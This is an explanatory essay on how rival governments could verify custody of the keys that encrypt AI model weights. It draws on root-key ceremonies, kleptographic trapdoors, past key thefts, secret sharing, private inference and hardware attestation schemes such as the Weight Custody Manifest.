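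The private half of the root key lives in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that make and use keys and are built not to release them. The steps below come from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) and PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025):

1. **Equipment.** PTI buys the modules directly from the manufacturer, which ships them in tamper-evident bags. On arrival, staff compare the serial numbers of the module and the bag with numbers that the manufacturer has sent separately.
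2. **Room.** The ceremony room lies behind several layers of access control, and nobody may be in it alone. The safes stand in a cage that people can reach only through this room. The computer that operates the module has no network connection.
3. **Activation.** Opening the safes and starting a module takes at least seven people in four roles. Three of them must come from a group of seven "crypto officers", members of the internet community who don't work for ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that publishes the root records.
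4. **Generation.** The module draws random numbers and computes the key pair internally. The administrator announces the fingerprint of the new key to the witnesses and exports the public half.
5. **Backup.** Staff copy the private key in encrypted form onto backup devices for each of the two sites and seal these in numbered bags.
6. **Transport.** Trusted staff carry the backups to the other site. If they lose the chain of custody for any package, PTI must treat the key as compromised and never use it.
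7. **Records.** Internal and outside witnesses attest that everyone followed the script. Cameras and computers record the ceremony, and an accounting firm audits the whole operation every year.
8. **Destruction.** Some time after a key retires, staff delete it from each module, check that it no longer appears there and destroy the old backups.

Every crypto officer's smartcard has the PIN 11223344, which IANA publishes in the policy, so the PIN adds no protection. The protection comes from the cards, the locked boxes that hold them and the number of people who must be present.

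PTI puts a figure on this protection. If 5% of its trusted people were dishonest, it calculates that the chance of finding a group able to work together would be less than one in a million. The numbers in the 2022 procedure reproduce this for the activation of a module. Each site has two people for each of four posts (administrator, internal witness and the controllers of the two safes), plus the seven crypto officers. The chance that at least one person in each post and at least three officers are dishonest is

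$$\left(1-0.95^2\right)^4 \times \sum_{j=3}^{7}\binom{7}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,7-j} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about one in three million. But the calculation assumes that people turn dishonest independently, which is reasonable for employees who might take a bribe. A government under suspicion could fill all four posts with loyal staff. The officers would then be the only obstacle, and at the same 5% rate the chance of finding three dishonest ones is about one in 270. If the government also chose the officers, the safeguard would be worth nothing, so a treaty would have to let the verifier appoint enough people to block any activation.

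### What an observer can confirm

PTI generated the current root key, KSK-2024, on April 26, 2024, in Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024) lists material that anyone can download, including the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the key generation log, and the signing computer's operating system with a fingerprint for checking it. The ceremony was scheduled to last most of a working day. According to slides by Filip, a crypto officer, the April 2023 ceremony for the previous key took 19 people three and a half hours and had a 44-page script.

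Nobody will ever use that 2023 key. In the month PTI generated it, PTI learned that the manufacturer would stop making its modules. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that the old modules have no function for moving a private key into another company's device, so changing hardware required a new key. A treaty verifier would welcome this restriction, because even the owner could not move its key to another company's device, however good the reason. This depends on the modules working as described.

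The new key began signing on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, with reports of some affected systems still under review, according to a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Computers that check DNSSEC signatures still accept the old key, KSK-2017. ICANN plans to revoke it on January 11, 2027, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Once these computers stop accepting the old key, a stolen copy will be of little use, unlike a leaked content key.

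Even this closely watched key exists in many copies. At the 2024 generation ceremony, PTI introduced two new working modules and four backup modules. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024) records that in July PTI introduced two more working modules at its other site, in El Segundo, California, and brought in two of the backups containing the key. That makes eight devices for one key within three months, so the declared set $D$ in the custody claim has at least eight members. Witnesses are there to support the claim that no copy exists outside $D$.

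| Stage | What an observer can confirm | What the observer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The serial numbers match the manufacturer's list | The manufacturer built what it described |
| Software | The signing computer's system matches the published one | The module's own internal software is honest |
| Generation | The announced fingerprint belongs to the published key | Nobody could have predicted the key |
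| Backup | Staff sealed the declared backup devices | The module sent no other copy out |
| Storage | The seals are intact at the next ceremony | Nobody got past a seal without leaving a mark |
| Deletion | The module no longer lists the key | No trace of the key remains in its memory |

A key spends nearly all its life in storage. PTI holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between the two sites, so outsiders see the modules at each site for perhaps 12 hours a year, or 0.14% of the time. The rest of the time, they rely on bags, safes, access logs and PTI's own cameras. Treaty inspectors could do better by adding their own seals and cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with stored nuclear material. If its inspectors lose sight of the material for a week, they have to measure it again, but no measurement can show whether a key has been copied. A gap in the record is therefore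 permanent, and the only safe response is to abandon the key, as IANA's rule requires when a package is lost.

The root key is also much easier to watch than a content key, which decrypts model weights. PTI uses the root key a few times a year to sign short files, and it can stay in a safe between ceremonies. A content key has to reach every chip that will run the model and stay in use there all day. Inspectors could watch a module generate the content key and wrap it for 10,000 approved chips in one session. But each chip unwraps it with its own device key, so inspectors would need an equally good record for 10,000 device keys, starting at the chip factory. They could watch the factory make these keys in large batches, which would take much more work than witnessing a one-day ceremony in Culpeper but less than watching months of training.

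### A copy that nobody made

The main weakness of a ceremony is that the equipment may produce a key its manufacturer can predict. The manufacturer could then obtain the key without taking it from the site. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) counts "independent derivation" of the private key as a compromise, just like its removal from a site.

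Suppose a module computes each key as

$$k = F(s, n),$$

where $F$ is a good cipher, $s$ is a secret that the manufacturer built in and $n$ counts the keys made so far. To anyone without $s$, the keys look perfectly random and pass every statistical test. The manufacturer can compute them at home whenever it likes. Inspectors could watch the module for its entire life and see no copy leave, because none has to.

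Software checks on the finished key don't help much. According to IANA's *KSK Software Maintenance Procedure*, a program checks that a new root key is well formed and that its two identifiers differ from those of every earlier key. These checks would catch a module that produced the same key twice, but not one that followed the formula above.

In the simple scheme, anyone who takes the module apart and finds $s$ can also predict its keys. Adam Young and Moti Yung (1996), in *The Dark Side of "Black-Box" Cryptography*, studied a version that prevents this and called the field kleptography. Their device holds the manufacturer's public key instead of $s$. It uses that key to encrypt a hint about each user's private key, then hides the result inside the public key that the user publishes. Only the manufacturer can read the hint, so someone who opens the device can discover the trick but can't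 use it. Someone who sees only the public keys can't tell that anything is wrong.

A published standard later had room for the same kind of trapdoor. In 2006, NIST approved a random number generator called Dual EC, which used two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve. It computed its output from $rQ$, where $r$ is a secret number, and its next internal state from $rP$. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in a 2007 talk that someone who had chosen the points could know a number $d$ with $P = dQ$. Since

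$$d\,(rQ) = r\,(dQ) = rP,$$

that person could work out the next state from about 32 bytes of output, and with it all later output. Nobody else could do so without solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

Shumow and Ferguson did not say that anyone knew $d$, and no public evidence has proved it. In September 2013, newspapers reported on leaked documents suggesting that the NSA had planted a weakness in the standard, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. The designers could have avoided suspicion by deriving $Q$ from a published phrase, much as people create Bitcoin addresses that nobody can spend from. The trapdoor also endangered users who trusted the NSA. In 2015, the network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) showed that an intruder had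 replaced Juniper's $Q$ with a different value in 2012.

A manufacturer can make predictable keys by accident. In 2017, Matúš Nemec, Marek Sýs and colleagues reported in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that chips from the German company Infineon had for years built RSA keys from primes with a hidden pattern. Breaking a 2,048-bit key with this flaw would take at most about 100 processor-years, compared with roughly a trillion GPU-years for a properly made one. Estonia had to replace the keys on some 750,000 identity cards. Products with the flaw had passed official security certification, so a certificate from a testing laboratory doesn't prove that a module's keys are random.

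ICANN planned to generate the root key KSK-2024 on new modules that were still under review for certification. It called this a low risk "given the vendor's reputation", assuming the modules would be certified before the key went into use. That is a sensible judgement for an organisation whose supplier has no interest in attacking it. Between rival governments, however, whoever makes the module is a party to the dispute. A module made by the prover's side may let the prover compute a hidden copy of the key, while one made by the verifier's side may let the verifier decrypt the model.

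Witnesses can't check a key's random numbers directly without learning the key. For example, a hundred public rolls of an ordinary die would give about 258 bits, enough for a content key, and no manufacturer could predict them. But anyone who watched the rolls or later saw the footage would know the key. Several parties can avoid this problem by each contributing a number that they keep hidden from the others.

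### Keys that left custody

In May 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, began reading email at organisations including the US State and Commerce Departments. It had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. A flaw in Microsoft's checks let those tokens open business and government mailboxes too. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

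The Board found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The company had examined 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it and that the attacker had a quantum computer. In September 2023, Microsoft said the group had probably used an employee's compromised account to get the key from a snapshot of a crashed system. It corrected this in March 2024, saying it had not found any such snapshot containing the key. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft.

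Microsoft was one of the world's most capable technology companies, owned all the systems involved and had strong reasons to find the answer. If it could not reconstruct the history of its own key, an outside inspector has little hope of reconstructing a rival's. This supports the case for watching a key from its creation instead of investigating later. The theft was discovered after the State Department noticed unusual access to its mail, but if a government secretly used its own model, there would be no such victim to notice.

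Microsoft had also intended to retire the key in March 2021. It rotated its consumer keys by hand, but stopped after this process contributed to a major outage that year, so the key stayed valid for more than two years past its planned end. Operators have a similar reason to put off key ceremonies if each one risks an outage.

British and American intelligence agencies reportedly broke into the network of Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards, and collected keys in bulk as the company sent them to mobile operators. Each SIM card contains a secret key that protects a phone's connection, and the operator needs the same key, so the design requires two copies. Jeremy Scahill and Josh Begley reported the theft in *The Great SIM Heist* (The Intercept, February 2015), based on documents from 2010 that Edward Snowden leaked.

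Gemalto replied within a week that such an operation had probably happened in 2010 and 2011. It said that the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen SIM keys on a massive scale, partly because by then it was using a secure transfer system with most customers. The number of keys that the agencies obtained remains unclear. Nobody outside the agencies seems to have known about the operation for almost five years, and the original keys kept working normally after they were copied. The case gives a practical reason to prefer device keys that a chip generates for itself over keys that a factory creates and sends to someone else.

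### Destroying the key instead of the data

If inspectors have a full record of a key, destroying it can substitute for destroying everything encrypted with it. Cryptographic erasure, applied to the content key instead of a drive's internal key, would then be a way around Barnett's deletion problem.

NIST accepts the method in its guidelines on wiping storage media, Special Publication 800-88, which it last revised in September 2025. But it attaches conditions, and a treaty would have difficulty with nearly all of them:

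- The owner must have encrypted the data before first storing it, so that no plaintext remains.
- The encryption and the key must be strong enough to protect the data for as long as it remains sensitive.
- The owner must be able to destroy every copy of the key, or every copy of the keys that wrap it.
- If a backup of the key exists outside the device, the owner should not rely on the method without high confidence in how people stored and managed that backup.

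A company that wipes its own disks can judge for itself how confident to be that the data is gone. Under a treaty, the other side must share that confidence, and its main evidence would be a history of the key that inspectors had witnessed.

ICANN revoked the first root key, KSK-2010, in January 2019. Larson (2019) explained in *Root zone KSK-2010 is now revoked* that the old key had to sign the announcement to prove that ICANN still had it. But no signature can prove that a key is gone. Some engineers wanted to keep KSK-2010 in case it could help computers that had been offline for years, but Prangnell (2019) announced in *Retention of the 2010 KSK* that the deletion would go ahead.

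Staff deleted the key in Culpeper on May 16, 2019, and in El Segundo 90 days later, so the private key existed until the second deletion. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 38* (2019) lists footage and logs of the second ceremony, along with a certificate that the critical components of two old modules had been destroyed. An observer can use these records to confirm that the declared modules and backups were destroyed. Confidence that nobody copied the key in the previous nine years depends on all the earlier ceremonies and the long periods between them. PTI promises only a method that "reasonably ensures" that the key can't be reconstructed from any remains.

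Inspectors could be surer that the modules were destroyed if they watched someone grind them up, as they could with a cluster's drives. The approved chips are a harder problem. If the developer has wrapped the content key for 10,000 chips, destroying the modules that generated it leaves 10,000 wrapped copies in circulation, and each chip can still unwrap its own. NIST's condition on wrapping keys therefore applies to every device key. Erasing the model permanently means erasing or destroying the device key in all 10,000 chips. If an owner reports that ten chips broke and were scrapped, ten possible copies remain unaccounted for.

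## Can a key exist without anyone ever holding all of it?

Two rivals, a prover and a verifier, can generate a key jointly. Each chooses part of the key and hides that part from the other, so neither has the whole key or has to trust the other's random numbers.

Suppose five parties want a 256-bit key. Each party $i$ draws a random 256-bit string $r_i$ on its own equipment and keeps it secret. The key is the XOR of all five strings:

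$$k = r_1 \oplus r_2 \oplus r_3 \oplus r_4 \oplus r_5.$$

If parties 1 to 4 pool their strings, they can compute $s = r_1 \oplus r_2 \oplus r_3 \oplus r_4$, which leaves $k = s \oplus r_5$. For any possible key $x$, exactly one value of $r_5$ would produce it, namely $s \oplus x$. Party 5 was equally likely to draw any value, so

$$\Pr[k = x \mid r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4] = 2^{-256}.$$

The four parties have the same chance of guessing the key as an outsider who knows none of the strings, however much computing power they have, so a quantum computer or a new attack on elliptic curves wouldn't help them. This is true even if all four used devices with predictable random numbers, provided party 5's device was sound.

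A party that saw the other four strings before choosing its own could set the key to any value it liked. Each party therefore publishes a cryptographic commitment to its string before anyone reveals theirs.

### Lost shares and colluding holders

With XOR, losing any one string destroys the key. In November 2025, this kind of loss ruined an election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). heise online's *WTF* reports that three trustees had each generated their own key pair so that the full decryption key was never in one place. The association's statement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, says that one trustee had "irretrievably lost" a private key and that nobody could recover the result. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* notes that the trustee was Moti Yung, co-inventor of kleptography. Turner reports for the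 news site DIGIT that the IACR decided to rerun the election with a scheme in which any two of the three trustees can decrypt.

Such threshold schemes go back to Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*. The idea is that three points determine a parabola but two do not. To split a key $k$ so that any three of five people can recover it, a dealer picks two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and forms

$$f(x) = k + ax + bx^2 \pmod p,$$

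where $p$ is a prime larger than any possible key. Person 1 gets $f(1)$, person 2 gets $f(2)$, and so on.

With toy numbers $p = 97$, $k = 42$, $a = 10$ and $b = 5$, the five shares are 57, 82, 20, 65 and 23. The first three people can recover the key by computing

$$k = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 171 - 246 + 20 = -55 \equiv 42 \pmod{97}.$$

If only the first two people cooperate, they know that $k = f(3) - 75$, but $f(3)$ could be any number from 0 to 96, and so could $k$. Shamir writes that too few pieces leave the secret "completely undetermined".

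With five holders, the designer can choose how many shares it takes to recover the key:

| Shares needed | Shares that can go missing | Colluding holders who still learn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 (as with XOR) | 0 | 4 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 of 5 | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to four, so a scheme that tolerates one more lost share also tolerates one fewer colluder. A 3-of-5 scheme doesn't work between two rivals, because however they divide the shares, one side gets at least three and can rebuild the key alone. They would do better to combine the two methods. Each side makes one half of an XOR key and then splits its half among its own officials with Shamir's scheme. An official can then lose a share without destroying the key, and neither side can rebuild the key without the other.

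### Keys that nobody assembles

Shamir's dealer knows the whole key, and under a treaty the dealer would probably be the party under suspicion. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. In a 3-of-5 version:

1. Each party $i$ picks its own random parabola $f_i$. The value $f_i(0)$ is its contribution to the key.
2. It privately sends each party $j$ the value $f_i(j)$ and publishes commitments to its coefficients, so that the others can check what they receive.
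3. Each party $j$ adds up the five values meant for it, including its own, to get its share $s_j$.
4. The shares lie on the sum of the five parabolas, so they are Shamir shares of $k = f_1(0) + \dots + f_5(0)$, a number that nobody has computed. The parties multiply the five public values $g^{f_i(0)}$ to get the public key $g^k$.

They can also decrypt without assembling $k$. In Elgamal's encryption scheme, the recipient gets a number $A$ and has to compute $A^k$. Parties 1, 2 and 3 each send only $A^{s_j}$, and anyone can combine these with the same multipliers as in the toy example:

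$$A^k = (A^{s_1})^{3}\,(A^{s_2})^{-3}\,A^{s_3}.$$

Unlike XOR sharing, this method depends on a mathematical problem staying hard, and a quantum computer could solve the one that Elgamal encryption relies on. Designers can build threshold schemes on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM, but these schemes are less mature. Valerio Cini, Russell Lai and Ivy Woo write in an abstract on the IACR news page (2025) that existing versions have large decryption shares, security proofs only against restricted attackers, or other drawbacks.

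### The verifier's own share

For a treaty, the simplest arrangement is to make the key $k = p \oplus v$, where the prover generates $p$ and the verifier generates $v$. The prover may copy $p$ as often as it likes, because $p$ alone reveals nothing about $k$. The verifier no longer needs proof that the prover has no hidden copy of the key, since the prover never had the key. The argument that questioning can't rule out a second copy doesn't apply here, because it depends on the prover having started with the secret.

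The verifier instead has to be sure that its own equipment drew $v$ unpredictably and that nobody has copied $v$ since. Neither is easy, as Microsoft's stolen signing key showed, but a government can inspect its own safes, staff and computers far more thoroughly than a rival's. This answers the objection about a key's size better than witnessing does. The verifier still depends on the prover in one respect, because $k$ must be the only thing that can open the weights.

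Only a party that holds a necessary share gets this assurance. A third country would have to trust that the prover and the verifier had not secretly pooled their halves. It could demand a share of its own, but every added share lets one more government stop the model by withholding its share. That does no harm if both sides have already withdrawn the model, but if the model is in daily use, the prover would be letting its rival shut it down. The prover would also lose the model if the verifier lost $v$, and since the model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, the prover would have a strong reason to keep a secret backup.

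### Ceremonies that need one honest participant

Cryptocurrency developers have tested joint secrets on a large scale. Some systems for proving facts about hidden data need public parameters of the form

$$g^{\tau},\ g^{\tau^2},\ g^{\tau^3},\ \dots,$$

and anyone who knows the secret number $\tau$ can forge proofs. In most of these ceremonies, participants take turns. Each one draws a secret $\tau_j$, raises the published values to the matching powers of $\tau_j$ and passes on the result. The final $\tau$ is the product of all the secrets, so nobody can rebuild it once a single participant has destroyed theirs. Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, in *SoK*, survey more than 40 such ceremonies. Contributors have to prove that they know $\tau_j$, but they can't prove that they later deleted it.

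In 2016, six people in six places used an early version of the method to create the parameters for Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the amounts people pay. Someone with the secret behind those parameters could have created coins undetected. According to Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, each participant bought a new computer, removed its wireless hardware before switching it on, and never connected it to a network. They carried messages to and from it on write-once DVDs, which left a permanent record of everything that went in. The company had also secretly hired a security firm, NCC Group, to run one of the six stations and try to break into a duplicate.

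Afterwards, the participants destroyed all the computers. In an eyewitness account, Fortune (2017) describes Josh Wilcox cutting one up with an angle grinder while Zooko Wilcox, Zcash's chief executive, threw the pieces into a fire pit.

None of this could convince someone who distrusted all six. Electric Coin Company concedes that the six could have staged the whole event, including the videos, and copied their secrets. Zooko Wilcox had picked the other five. One of them, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, wrote that it was "IMPOSSIBLE" to prove to a third party that the six had not colluded, according to CoinDesk (2016). The company kept nearly all the details secret until afterwards, although it let a journalist watch, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*.

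The serious flaw was in the mathematics. The research paper behind the ceremony called for some extra values that the system never used, and the participants published them. As Wang and colleagues explain, anyone with these values and one valid proof could forge more proofs and create coins without knowing the secret. The attack would therefore have worked even if all six participants had destroyed their secrets. Zcash's engineers found the error in March 2018, quietly removed the ceremony's records from the internet and disclosed the flaw in February 2019, after the network had moved to new parameters. There is no evidence that anyone exploited it.

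In the Powers of Tau ceremony of 2017–18, Zcash let anyone contribute to its new parameters. Andrew Miller, a Zcash adviser who had taken part in the 2016 ceremony, argued that with more participants "it becomes implausible that all of them could be compromised". CoinDesk (2017) wrote of hundreds or thousands of participants, but Wang and colleagues count 87 contributions to the general stage and 91 to a second stage specific to Zcash.

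Contributors no longer had to sign up in advance or stay online together, and each chose how to destroy their own secret. The design mixes in a public random number at the end to stop the last contributor from steering the result. Ceremonies often took that number from a recent Bitcoin or Ethereum block, which Wang and colleagues consider insecure because block producers can influence it.

Ethereum's 2023 KZG ceremony generated similar parameters, which Ethereum needed to handle more transactions. The Ethereum Foundation (2023) again promised security if one participant concealed their secret. The ceremony ran for 208 days and received 141,416 contributions, according to its final record (Ethereum Foundation, 2024). Fewer people than that took part, because many contributions came from linked accounts under one person's control. This didn't weaken security, since extra contributions can't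 undo an honest one.

Most people could contribute through a web page in about three minutes. A flaw in that page could have exposed many secrets at once, so volunteers wrote several independent programs, and 14 special contributions used unusual methods. Contributors drew random numbers from an explosion, lightning and a satellite. Safeguards for these contributions included using a computer with no network connection, then wiping and destroying it.

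All contributions went through one central computer, which could have rejected some of them. The Ethereum Foundation paid for an audit of the computer's software, partly to check that it wouldn't reject contributions by accident. The public parameters include $g^\tau$, so anyone who learned to compute $\tau$ from it would have the secret, even if all 141,416 contributors had destroyed their own secrets.

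These secrets are much easier to protect than a content key. A contributor needs $\tau_j$ for only minutes or hours and then wants to destroy it, so there are no backups to guard. The holders of a content key have to keep their shares, plus spares, safe for years and bring the shares together whenever a chip loads the model.

### Where the whole key appears

A chip can decrypt the weights only if $p$ and $v$ are combined somewhere. If they are combined on a computer that the prover controls, the prover can record $k$ the first time it runs the model and never need the verifier again. Distributed key generation has the same limit. The parties never have to assemble their private key, but they use it to decrypt the content key, which has to reach the chip whole. A sealed device could receive the content key and hide it from the device's owner, but the verifier would then have to trust the device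 as well as its own share.

The same problem arises when someone encrypts the weights. A developer who uses $k$ for this has had both the key and the plaintext. The two sides can avoid assembling $k$ at all by encrypting in layers, first with the prover's key and then with the verifier's:

$$C = E_v\big(E_p(W)\big).$$

The verifier never sees the weights $W$, and the prover never sees $v$. But the prover had $W$ from the start, and no arrangement of keys can ensure that it no longer has a copy.

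### Computing on split weights

Instead of splitting the key, the parties can split the weights and never put them back together. In secure multi-party computation, each weight is the sum of two random-looking numbers held by different parties, so $W = W_1 + W_2$. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying weights by an input $x$, and for a known input the parties can do this separately:

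$$Wx = W_1x + W_2x.$$

In a full system, the intermediate values are secret too, and the parties must exchange data to multiply them. The steps between multiplications, such as turning scores into probabilities, are harder to split and need many more exchanges. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) kept both the weights and the user's prompt secret while running LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and took around five minutes to produce one token.

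Progress since then has been slow. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems and found that the largest model run with conventional full protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. They also estimated the cost for a model with 70 billion parameters, which normally takes tens of milliseconds per token:

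| Method | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected for 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers, after a helper has prepared random data | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Three servers | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Two servers, partly computing on encrypted data | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| One server computing on encrypted data | 28 minutes | 4 hours |

At 27 minutes per token, an answer of 500 tokens would take more than nine days. The two-minute figure leaves out the helper's work, which would produce about 1.4 terabytes of data for each query. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, June 2026) made this method 1.24 to 1.5 times faster, which is useful but far from enough. Its default setting also treats the weights as public and protects only the user's input.

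A treaty would probably make it slower still, because the system would have to withstand a government that cheats. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the messages. Das and colleagues found only four designed for parties that break the rules. By comparison, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites an overhead of less than 7% for running a model in sealed hardware.

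### Giving each side some of the layers

Giving each party whole layers of the model takes far less overhead. Scher and Thiergart call this "bottlenecked, distributed inference". An internationally monitored data centre would hold a small but essential part of the model, perhaps a single layer, and the country's other data centres would hold the rest. Nobody could run the model without going through the monitored site, so the other sites could remain secret. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in one to five years.

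The two sites exchange only the intermediate results that pass between layers. If these are 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, each token requires sending about 33 kilobytes in each direction. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing software that spreads a 70-billion-parameter model over volunteers' computers reaches 6 tokens per second. That is almost 10,000 times faster than the three-server estimate.

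But the missing layer may be easy to replace. The prover sees the layer's input and output for every token, which is ideal data for training a substitute. Scher and Thiergart recognise this danger and again warn about insiders. The site would also see only intermediate results, so they suggest sending it every input and output and having it rerun a small sample to check what the model is doing. This would show the monitors everything the model is used for.

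A verifier could make a substitute harder to produce by holding half of the layers, but it would also need about half of the computing power. It would have to guard hundreds of gigabytes instead of 32 bytes. However, an egress limit works well for a file of that size, and the verifier would control the limit.

This works only if the prover never had the verifier's layers, so the two sides would have to divide the model before training began. Long and colleagues have designed such a system for groups of volunteers who want to train a model together without anyone being able to take it away. Each participant trains only some of the layers. Because a participant might leave and rejoin to collect the others, the system regularly scrambles the connections between neighbouring layers. One side multiplies its weights by a random matrix $T$ and the other by the inverse, so the effects cancel out:

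$$(VT)(T^{-1}U) = VU.$$

After scrambling, layers from different times no longer fit together. In tests on a model with about a billion parameters, scrambling every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time. Repairing a model made of mismatched layers took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch. That figure doesn't apply to a single missing layer, because the tests scrambled every connection between layers.

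Long and colleagues ran everything on one machine, trained only small models and assumed that most participants were honest. Two rival governments could keep a fixed division without scrambling, but they would have to train the model together from the start. That might suit a joint project, but it can't help with a model one of them has already trained alone.

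## Does hardware that never releases its key settle the question?

A chip needs the whole key to decrypt the weights, however two rivals divide it. A sealed device could create and use the key without ever releasing it, so the owner could not copy it. The verifier would then have to confirm that the device works as its maker claims and that nobody has broken into it.

### How a chip attests to its own key

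Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by RAND, an American research institute, that defines five levels of security for model weights. For the top two, RAND wants the encryption key generated and stored inside a TEE that also resists physical attack. An outsider can check such a key in four steps:

1. At the factory, the chip receives an attestation key, and the maker certifies that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
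2. Later, the chip draws random numbers from its own circuits and computes a new key. It stores the key where no command can read it out.
3. The chip signs a report that covers the new key's public half or fingerprint, how the key came about, and a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the software the chip has loaded. The report also includes a fresh random number from the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old one.
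4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the maker's root key, and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

Many hardware security modules record a key's origin using a standard called PKCS #11. One of its flags is true only if the device generated the key itself, and another is true only if the key has never been exportable. The second flag describes the key's past, which no challenge to the key could reveal. But a key with this flag may still have copies, because some modules let their owner clone a "non-exportable" key into a backup module of the same make.

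A content key that never left its module could decrypt weights only inside that module. To run a model on many chips, the module has to encrypt the content key for each chip and send it out. Verifiers then need to check that the key has left only in encrypted form, and only for chips on an agreed list.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one way to build this, which is to run a key management service inside the enclave. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service would have to run without interruption and keep the key in encrypted memory. A power cut would destroy the key. That wouldn't bother a verifier, but an operator would want a backup enclave with the same key, and the verifier would have to check that one too.

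### What the signature rests on

A correct signature is useful only if several other things are true, and most of them are out of the verifier's sight:

| What the verifier relies on | What a hidden failure would allow |
|---|---|
| The design has no way to release a key | The owner reads the key out with ordinary software |
| The factory followed the design and kept no records | Someone has the key without ever touching the chip |
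| The maker certifies only real chips | A program on a laptop passes for an approved chip |
| Opening the chip destroys its keys | The owner opens one chip and copies its device key |
| The approved software never exports the key or the weights | The owner collects them from a genuine, intact chip |

A false certificate is an especially easy way to cheat. The prover makes a key pair on a laptop and has a cooperative chip maker certify the public key as belonging to a new chip. The module checks the certificate and wraps the content key for this nonexistent chip, and the prover unwraps it on the laptop. Every real chip is still genuine, counted and intact. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who has a chip's key or can certify one can produce valid reports about any software without having the chip.

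A verifier can prevent this by refusing to accept certificates alone. It could require a fixed list of public keys, compiled while inspectors had the chips in front of them. If the list has 10,000 entries and the racks hold 10,000 chips, no entry can belong to a chip that doesn't exist.

The software in the last row is easier to examine, because both sides can read its source code and build it independently to confirm they get the same program. But the measurement may not cover everything that affects how the program behaves. According to Gloria Z, the security company Trail of Bits stressed this problem in its audit of a private AI service for WhatsApp. If a setting outside the measurement can turn on a diagnostic mode, the chip will sign the same report whether or not the owner has turned it on. The owner can also reload an approved version that turns out to have a flaw, and exploit the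 flaw, unless the verifier withdraws its approval.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside such protected hardware, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. It is for developers whose customers want to run a confidential model on their own computers. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said the standard "protects the model from the customer" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

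The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware evidence that the developer will accept. The developer and a custodian both sign it, and the custodian runs a key broker, which holds the content key. Siddique explains the exchange in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

1. The software that will run the model asks the broker for a challenge $n$, a random number that works only once.
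2. The software supplies a temporary public key $t$. The hardware signs this key together with the challenge and the measurement $m$, using its attestation key $a$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_a(m \,\|\, n \,\|\, t).$$

3. The broker checks the signature, the certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether $m$ is on the manifest's list. If the manifest requires a GPU, the broker checks evidence from that too.
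4. If everything matches, the broker locks the content key with $t$ and sends it. Someone who merely relayed another machine's evidence can't open the package.
5. The software has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to do so, it must stop running the model and wipe the key.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. According to Pogorelec, the public demonstration instead runs the broker and the model's software in a single ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique changed the measurement there, the broker correctly refused to release the key.

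The standard also comes with 91 test cases covering signatures on the manifest, the release of keys, custody while the model runs, and models derived from the original. All 91 pass, but they use invented root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Siddique describes them as a self-test rather than independent certification. They are good evidence that the program applies its rules correctly, but they can't show that a particular chip hides its key.

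He also warns that approving software doesn't make it safe, because an approved program with an export function can still export the weights. The reference code also can't guarantee by itself that a real machine has wiped its memory. A customer with a contract to honour may accept both limits more easily than a government checking a rival would.

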